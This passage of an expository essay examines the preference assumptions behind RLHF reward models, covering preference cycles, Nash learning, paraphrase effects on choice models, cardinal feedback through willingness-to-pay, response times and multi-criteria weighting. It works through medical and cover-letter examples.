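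They also argued that breaking weak stochastic transitivity does not prove that a person's preferences are intransitive. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains why by distinguishing two accounts of variable choices. A person may have one fixed order and make errors, or she may have several orders and switch between them from one judgment to the next. Suppose a rater ranks three essays A, B, C on some days, B, C, A on others, and C, A, B on the rest, equally often. Each day's ranking is transitive, but over many days she prefers A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A.

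This is the most extreme cycle that changing rankings can produce. Every ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200. If each were 75 percent, she would have to be intransitive on some individual days, or the figures would have to result from sampling error.

Even if this argument shows that the rater is rational, it does not help the developer. A reward model gives each essay one score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which each essay is preferred to the next two-thirds of the time, whether the rater is confused or sensibly changes her standards. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, scores can match the direction of every preference if and only if there is no cycle. For a reward model, only the presence and size of cycles in the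 choice probabilities matter.

### The evidence from comparisons of model responses

Papers on tuning often treat cycles in human preferences as established. Raheja and Pochhi say that human preferences exhibit them. *REBEL* argues that cycles become much more likely as the number of possible responses grows, and cites the high disagreement between raters as a sign. But disagreement is weak evidence of cycles, because two people with opposite rankings disagree about every pair without producing one.

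Direct evidence would come from having the same raters judge all three pairs among three responses to one prompt, preferably several times. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (March 2025) noted that no curated data set of intransitive human preferences existed. More data have appeared since then, but not the kind needed to test whether people's preferences are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but tested transitivity in language models that judge such answers, not in the human raters.

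Arena votes cannot provide this evidence either, because different people cast them on different prompts. The pooled votes might form a cycle among three models because one model is good at code and another at poetry, even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Cycles can also arise by chance when models are closely matched.

Developers may also remove evidence of cyclic preferences before anyone can study it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers treat cycles as inconsistent labels. They correct these labels or give them less weight if they conflict with a reference model fitted to human judgments. This makes sense if most cycles are errors. But if the reference model gives each response a single score, it can never predict a cycle, so the check would count a genuine cycle as an error.

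Finding no cycles in preference data does not show that preferences are transitive, because there may be too little data to reveal a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and checking whether the data are strong enough to reject this. For three responses ranked A, B, C, where the higher-ranked response in each pair is preferred 60 percent of the time, Toyoda's formula requires about 106 judgments of each pair at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it is preferred 75 percent of the time, 17 judgments of each pair are enough. The test assumes that judgments are independent, but a rater who compares the same two responses 106 times will remember her answer. It also requires the same number of judgments for every pair, whereas in RLHF most pairs have one or none.

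Chawla and colleagues ran a fuller test on seven language models. For each task, they asked each model to compare every pair of 50 items, such as jokes or people in a moral dilemma, in both orders and with four wordings. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had one score per item and random noise. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was too large for noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. These results don't show whether human raters have cyclic preferences, but the method would work on people willing to judge the same pairs repeatedly.

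### Models that do not need a single score

A general preference model predicts the result of each comparison without giving each response a single score. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, such a model computes a number s(A, B) for each pair, with the condition that s(B, A) = −s(A, B), and the probability that A beats B is σ(s(A, B)). In the Bradley-Terry model, s is the difference between two scores. A simple alternative places each response at a point in a plane, A at (a₁, a₂) and B at (b₁, b₂), and sets

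s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1.13, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 75 percent of the time.

A preference model's ability to represent cycles is useful only if the data contain them. To test its general preference model, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so one comparison in a cycle might use honesty and the next helpfulness. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that people choose in cycles.

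One compromise is to split preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part that goes in circles. For the raters who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 75 percent of the time each, all three log-odds are 1.10. The decomposition used by Okahara and colleagues gives the steps from A to B and from B to C a score gap of 0.73 each, and adds a circular part of 0.37 running from A to B to C and back to A. The score gap between A and C is then 1.46, which the circular part reduces to about 1.10. These raters have a clear order, so a circular part shows only that scores alone do not fit the preferences, and there is not necessarily a cycle.

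*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses raters prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that people prefer.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent of the time, and C to A 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score because A wins most often overall. It then predicts that A will beat C 60 percent of the time, although raters prefer C to A that often. If we ignore the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, maximizing the score means always writing A. The Nash policy writes C two thirds of the time, and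 A and B one sixth of the time each. No single response or other mixture beats this policy more than half of the time.

That guarantee holds on average over many conversations, but the man taking warfarin receives only one answer. He would get B one time in six, although 90 percent of raters prefer A to B. If some response beats every other response, the Nash policy without the brake always produces that one, even if there are cycles among the others. So Nash learning matters most when the cycle includes the best responses, and nobody has shown how often that happens with human raters. Nash learning also drops transitivity but still assumes completeness, because the preference model has to assign a probability that the candid answer is preferred to the consoling one, even if nobody could say which is better.

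### Adding a paraphrase

The independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns choices among more than two responses. Suppose raters choose A and B equally often, and the developer then adds A′, a paraphrase of A. Under Luce's rule all three have the same weight, so raters should choose each a third of the time. But if half of the raters want what A says and do not care how it is worded, they will split evenly between A and A′, giving each a quarter of the choices, and B will keep its half.

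Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use guesses about someone's favorite pet to illustrate the problem. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". They argue that human preferences for text generally violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has others that mean virtually the same thing. A writer could vary the word order, synonyms and examples in a 600-word answer about back pain in an enormous number of ways without any reader caring, and the number grows quickly with length. In RLHF, responses often come from the same language model, which makes near-duplicates even more likely.

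When similar options split the votes of people who like them, a reward model can learn the reverse of what most people prefer. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60 percent of people want one kind of message and 40 percent want another. Everyone chooses from two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. Each message of the popular kind gets 30 percent of the choices, and the other message gets 40 percent. A model that assumes Luce's rule then scores the less popular kind higher by ln(0.40 / 0.30), or 0.29. If people had seen one message of each kind, the popular kind would have scored higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41.

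The damage is greater when the language model already writes mostly the popular kind. Suppose it does so a fraction ζ of the time, and each question shows k messages drawn from the model. In a simplified setting where people care only about the kind of message, Xu and colleagues prove that tuning ends up producing only the less popular kind, given enough data, if the share of people who want the popular kind is below

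F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

This result applies to questions with at least three messages. If the model writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time and each question has four messages, the threshold is 66 percent, so a 60 percent majority loses. With two messages, the threshold is exactly one half for any ζ, which fits their finding that reward models trained on pairs choose the majority's kind.

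Another experiment tested the effect on a neural network reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. When each training comparison contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. When each contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each was chosen about 23 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the GPT-3.5 answer. Because the experiment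 used one prompt and no human raters, it shows how the fitting method handles such choices but doesn't measure how often people make them.

### When pairs avoid the problem

Ordinary RLHF largely avoids this reversal because raters see only two responses at a time. Xu and colleagues find that reward modeling and direct preference optimization fail in this way only when questions include more than two responses. The problem can therefore arise in setups like OpenAI's 2019 work, in which raters picked the best of four continuations, and in products that suggest several replies to a customer service agent and learn from the one the agent sends.

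Splitting a larger choice into pairs afterward does not necessarily help. Suppose a developer records that the chosen message beat each of the others. In the example with two popular messages and one less popular one, each popular message beats the less popular one in 30 percent of the questions and loses to it in 40 percent, so the less popular message still gets the higher score. Asking for a full ranking is safer because the 60 percent who want the popular kind would rank both popular messages above the other one, and the pairs taken from their rankings would include both of these preferences.

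Some tuning methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of a message's probability as its score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of message, which has 10 equivalent versions, to another kind, which has 100. To match people's choices, the method makes each version of the popular kind 1.5 times as likely as each version of the other. The popular kind then has a total weight of 15 against 100, so the tuned model writes it only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration. They expect both methods to favor long answers even when most people prefer a short one, because long messages have more equivalent versions.

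*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that near-duplicates can also affect reward models fitted to pairs, since adding a near-copy of an existing response can significantly change the scores from a standard regularized fit. The flawed copy of the long warfarin answer had this effect, although every rater saw only two answers at a time.

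## How much better one response is, and choice under risk

A rater may rank every response consistently without saying how much better one is than another. A ranking is all a developer needs if the chatbot can always give the best response. Choosing between a chatbot that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous and one that is always mediocre also requires knowing how much better an excellent response is than a mediocre one, and how much worse a dangerous one is. Decision analysts learn this by asking people about gambles or asking them to compare differences in value, but RLHF developers usually ask raters neither kind of question.

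### Gambles between responses

Suppose an analyst is helping a hospital pharmacist choose a chatbot for patients. The pharmacist has ranked three answers to the warfarin question. Answer A, the best, is the short warning. Answer B is the long answer that mentions the bleeding risk in its ninth point. Answer C says ibuprofen is safe if the man takes it with food.

In a standard gamble, the analyst offers her B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjusts p until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at p = 0.8, and we set the utility of A to 1 and the utility of C to 0, then

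u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem says when numbers like this can represent a person's preferences. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists its four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for gambles as well as for single responses. The other two, for any gambles L, M and N, are:

- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
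- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of this function are arbitrary. The independence axiom is a different assumption from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, despite the similar name.

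Continuity guarantees that the analyst can find a suitable p, and independence lets her reuse that value in other gambles. A chatbot that writes A 90 percent of the time and C 10 percent of the time has an expected utility of 0.9, so the pharmacist should prefer it to one that always writes B. If she had been indifferent only at p = 0.99, she should prefer the chatbot that always writes B, even though her ranking of the three answers would be the same.

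The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem suits a language model better than a rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the theorem's probabilities as objective chances, and a language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, but a rater compares two finished texts. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* point out that maximizing expected reward assumes preferences of the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind. According to the notes, no known training experiment had asked people about distributions of outputs, such as whether they would prefer a reliably mediocre output or a 90 percent chance of a great one.

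Such questions might show that the independence axiom fails. Suppose the pharmacist finds two dosing schedules equally good but wants every patient to get the same one, so that nurses don't mix up the schedules. She would rather have a chatbot that always recommends one schedule than one that alternates. Under the axioms, she would be indifferent. Someone choosing a chatbot to write birthday poems might break the same axiom by preferring variety. No score for single responses can represent either preference.

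People may also misjudge the probabilities. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people weigh outcomes by distorted probabilities. If the pharmacist treats an 80 percent chance as 60 percent, the utility of B is 0.6, but the analyst will record 0.8.

### Strength of preference without gambles

The analyst could instead ask which is the bigger improvement, replacing C with B or replacing B with A. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, built a theory on such judgments, which they call preference differences. If these judgments are consistent enough, they provide a measurable value function without any reference to chance. This function is an interval scale, so the sizes of gaps can be compared.

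Suppose the pharmacist considers the two improvements equal. B then has a value of 0.5, halfway between C and A. Its utility can still be 0.8, because she may dislike risk and want more than an even chance of A before she gives up a guaranteed B. An analyst who uses 0.5 to choose between gambles would ignore her caution.

Some economists doubted that strength of preference meant anything when no risk was involved. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage called riskless utility "almost obsolete", and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If the pharmacist always chooses between certain outcomes, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences. Dyer and Sarin avoid this objection only by asking her a new kind of question, and her answer may be hard to check against her behavior.

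Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that analysts often rely on strength of preference without realizing it. For example, an analyst might score flats from 0 to 100 for quietness without asking how much rent the family would pay for a quieter one. In a dialogue in the paper, Dyer says that this practice assumes a measurable value function, and Smith objects that people do it all the time without mentioning the assumption. A developer who averages raters' 1-to-7 scores for responses makes a similar assumption.

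### Why an average needs more than a ranking

Any scores that preserve a ranking's order can represent it. The pharmacist's ranking of A, B, C fits scores of 3, 2 and 1, but also 100, 2 and 1. With the first set, a chatbot that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 2, the same as one that always writes B. With the second set, the first chatbot averages 50.5 and the other still averages 2. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine which chatbot is better.

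Tuning maximizes the average score over many prompts and sampled responses. An improvement on one prompt can make up for a decline on another, so the developer needs to measure the size of each change in a common unit. Raters only say which response is better, so the developer estimates the sizes with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the more often raters choose one response over another, the larger the gap in quality between them.

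Suppose one tuned model corrects a dangerous dose in an answer about medicine, and another corrects a spelling mistake in each of two cover letters. Raters prefer each corrected text to the original 95 percent of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives every correction the same score gap of ln 19, or 2.94. If the three prompts are equally common, the spelling model gains 5.89 in total and the dose model gains 2.94. A developer who chooses by total score would pick the spelling model and leave the dangerous dose uncorrected.

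This problem disappears if one model can make all three corrections, since that model is the best whatever the corrections are worth. But a language model has limited capacity, and the tuning penalty limits how far it can move from its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while they tuned a model with direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. The rater may have made an odd choice in some of these, so the figure is only rough evidence of how often one prompt improves at another's expense.

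### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model if it receives only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt, however many it receives.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. For example, a clinic and a proofreading company might each be choosing between the same two models. One model gives the right dose but misspells a word in a cover letter. The other spells everything correctly but gives the wrong dose. The clinic and the company both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and correct spelling to a mistake, so their raters produce identical comparisons. But the clinic wants the first model, and the company wants the second. An algorithm given the same data will make the same choice for both, so it must be wrong for one of them.

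The "best" model here is the one that a single developer prefers, so the theorem does not depend on disagreement between raters. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four axioms. They then adapt a result from decision theory by treating each prompt as a possible state of the world, and a model as a plan that specifies a gamble over responses for each state. The developer's preferences can then be represented by

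U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that model π writes response y to prompt x. The score r includes how much the prompt matters. A developer can add a separate constant to r for each prompt without changing the preferences, but can only multiply r by one positive number for all prompts together. The constants are what comparisons already leave undetermined, and they do no harm in tuning. The common multiplier is the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model sets the unit for each prompt by how noisy the choices are on that prompt.

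There are two ways around the theorem. One is to ask different ordinal questions. The clinic could settle the matter by saying which of the two models it prefers, without giving any numbers. A standard gamble also needs only a choice between two options. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* calls for cardinal feedback, but it would be more accurate to say that ordinal answers about single prompts are not enough. Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest, as future work, inferring cardinal ratings from choices between lotteries.

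The other way out is noise. In the theorem, each pair has a fixed winner, whereas real raters' choices vary.

### What choice frequencies can measure

If the noise model is right, choice frequencies identify the gaps in utility between responses. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with known utilities and found that the gaps from a Bradley-Terry fit were positively correlated with the true gaps. They also argue that RLHF would probably work badly if the gaps it learned were arbitrary. But they accept that comparing poems only with poems and code only with code does not connect the two sets of scores.

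In the spelling example, suppose the corrected dose is worth 100 to the developer and each spelling correction is worth 0.2. If the noise had its standard size in these units, only 55 percent of raters would prefer the correctly spelled letter, because σ(0.2) = 0.55. In practice almost everyone prefers it, because the mistake is easy to see and nothing else differs. For 95 percent to prefer it, the noise would have to be about a fifteenth of its standard size. The Bradley-Terry model can recover importance only if, on a scale that measures importance, raters' choices are equally noisy for spelling and for doses. A difference can be obvious without mattering much, so there is no reason to expect the noise to be equal.

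### Asking raters for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask raters for their willingness to pay, a method that economists use to value things like clean air or new products. The rater chooses the better response and enters the most she would spend to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, she would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. The reward model then minimizes

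(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)²

where w is her payment. A payment of 5 means that this improvement is worth five improvements priced at 1, whatever the prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of rating language models, and collected more than 25,000 judgments of chatbot responses. The raters reported that naming a price made each item take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer, a figure Whitfill and Slocum call anecdotal.

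The payments were hypothetical, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. If every rater exaggerated every price by the same factor, the relative sizes of the prices would still be right. But raters might exaggerate more for medical advice than for cover letters, because naming a large amount seems responsible, and the fitted scores would contain that bias.

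Using money also requires assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear, which means that a dollar is worth the same to the rater however much she has already spent. Her prices should then add up, so if she would pay $1 to replace C with B and $2 to replace B with A, she should pay $3 to replace C with A. They also divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, to put raters who name large and small numbers on the same scale.

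The rater also isn't buying the response for herself, so she has to imagine what better advice is worth to a patient, or to the developer, who may value it differently. If she overlooks a wrong dose, she will offer nothing to correct it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments showed that people's prices can contradict their choices, because people shift their prices toward a prominent number. A response's length might similarly influence the price a rater gives it.

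### Evidence that the prices mean something

Whitfill and Slocum show two examples, picked at random from the low and high prices. In the low-priced example, both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family". In the high-priced example, one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was only "#NAME?". That text is a spreadsheet error message, so the language model probably did not write it. The rater was right to put a high price on replacing it, but we can learn little from this example about real differences between responses.

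They also compared the distribution of prices with a logistic curve and found that the prices were more concentrated around the center, with thinner tails. They count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But under that model, only the noise in each choice has to follow a logistic curve. The score gaps between pairs of responses can have any distribution, so this comparison does not really test the model.

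The most prominent result is from Whitfill and Slocum, who fitted one model to payments and another to choices alone, then tested how well the reward differences implied by each model predicted payments not seen in training. The model fitted to payments had a mean squared error 55.92 percent lower than the model fitted to choices alone.

This comparison favors the model trained on payments because the test measures how well each model predicts payments. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline, which Whitfill and Slocum do not report. Suppose the payments have a variance of 1, and the choice-trained model's predictions have the same average and variance but are uncorrelated with the payments. The model's mean squared error would be 2. A model that always predicted the average payment would have an error of 1, which is 50 percent lower, even though it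 makes the same prediction for every pair. The result suggests that payments contain a learnable pattern, but it does not show that payments measure what matters to a developer.

Whitfill and Slocum ran a more direct test by asking raters about whole models. They constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Raters judged the responses to each prompt, named their prices, and then said which model they preferred overall. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the preferred model. The method that used the payments succeeded in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and the method that used only the choices succeeded in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method succeeded in 91.7 percent and the choice method in 33.3 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either answer counted as a success if the rater liked both models equally.

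This is the best evidence in the paper because it tests the trade-off that the theorem describes, but it may overstate the benefit. Raters who had just named three prices could add them up when choosing a model, which may explain part of the agreement. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that gave promising results.

### Tuning a language model on payments

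Whitfill and Slocum then tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters, using either ordinary direct preference optimization or a version that fits the payments. In one experiment, a reward model scored responses in place of human raters. One method received the exact difference between two scores, while the other received only which score was higher. The model tuned on exact differences ended with an average score 50 percent higher, and after 2,000 training steps it already scored higher than the other model did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful strength of preference would be if developers could measure it perfectly, but human payments contain noise and bias that the simulation left out.

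With the real payments, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | Tuned on choices | Tuned on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rater's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
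| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the model tuned on payments did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on pairs that differed only in style. But most of these figures are close to the 50 percent that guessing would produce, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. They describe the last result as almost 55 percent more wins, a gain of 2.1 percentage points.

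The results also depended heavily on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, the model tuned on payments agreed with raters 65 percent of the time, and the other model did so 50 percent. At 0.25, each model agreed with raters only 34 percent of the time. The model tuned on payments did better on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, but that measure uses the same numbers the model learned from. Scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness barely differed.

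### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many developers already collect a simpler measure of strength by asking raters whether a response is slightly or much better. A rater could mark the spelling correction "slightly better" and the corrected dose "much better". These labels provide some of the missing information if she uses them in the same way for every prompt, but not if she takes "much better" to mean "much better than usual for a cover letter".

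MACBETH, an MCDA method that Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, turns similar labels into a numerical scale. The decision-maker describes each difference as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software looks for scores in which every difference in a stronger category is larger than every difference in a weaker one. Suppose the pharmacist calls the step from B to A weak and the step from C to B strong. Calling the step from C to A moderate would be inconsistent, because it includes the step she called strong. The software flags the conflict so that she can change an answer. Many scales may fit even consistent answers, so the analyst asks her to confirm or adjust the numbers.

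RLHF usually has no such step. Meta used graded labels for its Llama 2 model by subtracting a margin m from the score gap in the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

A larger margin makes the reward model score the two responses further apart. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer one response, which alone would imply a gap of 1.10. If every comparison of the pair has a margin of 1 in favor of the chosen response, the fitted gap depends on the developer's number as well as the raters' answers. In MACBETH, the analyst checks such a number against the rater's judgment of other pairs, but nobody checks the margin this way. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the scale of training increased.

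Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the preference-strength labels. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. They tested it on MultiPref, a data set in which crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. To allow for differences between raters, they compared labels only within each rater's judgments. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 0.6 percentage points higher than with the Bradley-Terry model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two categories may be too few, and raters may be poor at judging the strength of their own preferences.

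### Agreement between raters

MultiPref also contains four judgments of each pair, so Kaufmann and colleagues could use agreement between raters as a sign of preference strength. This worked better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. The method matched the ordinary model trained on the full data while using about 30 percent fewer pairs. However, each pair needs four judgments, so a developer who would otherwise collect one per pair would not save labor.

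Repeated judgments do not show which of the two corrections matters more. All four raters will probably prefer the correctly spelled letter, and all four will prefer the correct dose if they notice the difference. Agreement can help a reward model learn which preferences are reliable, which may explain the better accuracy. But agreement measures importance only if raters agree more about things that matter more.

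### How long the rater takes

Response time is cheaper to collect, because a website can record it without asking anything extra. Psychologists often explain it with the drift-diffusion model. As a person compares two options, evidence accumulates in favor of one or the other, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and she decides. The greater her preference, the faster the evidence accumulates on average. If v is the difference in utility and the thresholds are at plus and minus b, then

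P(A beats B) = σ(2bv)

As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note, this is the Bradley-Terry model if we ignore the time. The average time to decide is

(b / v) · tanh(bv)

Decision time is most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With b = 1/2, a gap of 2.94 gives a 95 percent preference. Doubling the gap raises the preference only to 99.7 percent, a change that a developer would need many judgments to detect, but it cuts the average decision time by 45 percent. If we count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is v/b, which is proportional to the gap. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines choices and times this way to recover a linear signal about the reward.

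Most of the supporting evidence comes from simple choices. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. In MCDA, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses response time. In that study, 30 people compared mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. The researchers treated a slow answer as a sign that two contracts were close in value, and a long look at a criterion as a sign of its importance. They report that adding both kinds of data brought the fitted model closer to people's preferences.

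A phone contract fits in a small table, but long responses take time to read. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) separates the time a person needs to take in the options from the time needed to decide, and treats the first as fixed. The two original warfarin answers total 750 words, so reading them takes about three minutes at 250 words a minute. If a person then takes five seconds to decide when the preference is strong and ten when it is weak, a 3 percent change in reading speed would hide the difference.

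Kaufmann and colleagues tested response time as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, but it performed poorly even when they grouped judgments to account for differences between raters and in text length. They suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, may have obscured any link between time and strength, and that a simpler form might work better. There is little other evidence from long text because, according to Echenique and colleagues, standard data sets do not yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception.

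Even perfectly recorded response times would not necessarily show how much a difference matters. A rater can spot a spelling mistake at a glance, but she may spend several minutes checking a dose. A developer who treats fast answers as strong preferences would then conclude that she cares more about the spelling.

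## Splitting quality into criteria and weighing them

A developer who wants a corrected dose to count for more than a corrected spelling could treat dosing and spelling as separate criteria and decide how much each matters. MCDA usually works this way, and developers increasingly do something similar when they train models on rubrics instead of overall preferences. In MCDA, however, scores on separate criteria can be combined only under certain conditions, and long responses often don't meet them.

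### What a set of criteria has to satisfy

Hüllermeier and Słowiński define a criterion as something that gives each option a number, so that comparing two options in that respect requires only comparing their numbers. They cite Bernard Roy's requirement that a family of criteria be exhaustive, monotonic and non-redundant. In an exhaustive family, two options with the same scores on all the criteria are equally good. In a monotonic family, raising one score and leaving the others alone never makes an option worse. In a non-redundant family, the analyst cannot drop any criterion without losing something.

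Monotonic criteria are hard to find for text. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and rewarded it on nine measures. One, METEOR, scores how closely the review's wording matches the paper's. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect score is not ideal, because the review would have to be long enough to contain everything in the paper.

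Redundant criteria are a common problem in rubrics. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

### When scores can be added

The most common model in MCDA is the additive value function,

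U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + u₂(g₂(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a))

where gᵢ(a) is option a's score on criterion i, and uᵢ converts that score into value. The functions can be curved, so improving accuracy from 20 to 40 may be worth more than improving it from 80 to 100. In a weighted sum, each uᵢ is a straight line and its weight is an exchange rate. If accuracy has twice the weight of clarity, two points of clarity always make up for one point of accuracy.

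Weighted sums also need cardinal scores, because adding scores from ordinal scales is meaningless, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this problem because each has only one step, and its weight is the value of that step.

An additive function also requires preferential independence, meaning that preferences over some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more criteria and some technical conditions, an additive function can represent a person's preferences if and only if every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest.

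Suppose two responses tell the man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for him, but only the second adds a dose, a schedule and a confident explanation of why the combination is harmless. The extra detail makes the second response worse, because he is more likely to act on it. If the advice were correct, the same amount of detail would make the response better. An additive function cannot represent this, because it gives detail the same value whether or not the advice is correct.

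An analyst would probably respond by changing the criterion. "Amount of detail" could become "amount of correct and relevant detail", since more of that is better in every response. But someone would then have to check each detail, and raters often miss false claims.

Interactions can also be milder than this. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of choosing a computer. Fast processors usually cost more, so a computer that is both fast and cheap may be worth more to a buyer than the sum of the separate values of its speed and its price. A faster computer is still better at any given price.

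### A weight needs a range

Suppose an expert scores each answer in the earlier example from 0 to 100, both the plain one that correctly warns against ibuprofen and the polished one that says it is safe with food.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Polished answer | 30 | 90 | 95 |

With equal weights, the polished but false answer wins by 71.7 to 60. If accuracy gets half the weight and completeness and clarity get a quarter each, the plain answer wins by 67.5 to 61.3. When completeness and clarity share the remaining weight equally, the polished answer wins whenever accuracy has less than about 44 percent of the total. The winner therefore depends on the weights as well as the scores. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that evaluators should distinguish winners that follow from the rubric from those that depend on a further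 trade-off, and should state that trade-off.

An expert's claim that accuracy is "five times as important" as clarity has no definite meaning until we know how much each can vary. Similarly, rent matters a great deal to the family if the flats differ by $900 a month and very little if they differ by $20.

Swing weighting includes each criterion's range in the question. The analyst asks the pharmacist to imagine a response with the worst score on every criterion and to say which criterion she would most like to raise from worst to best. She chooses accuracy, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. She then values the full improvement in completeness at 40 points and the one in clarity at 20. Dividing each value by the total of 160 gives weights of 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent.

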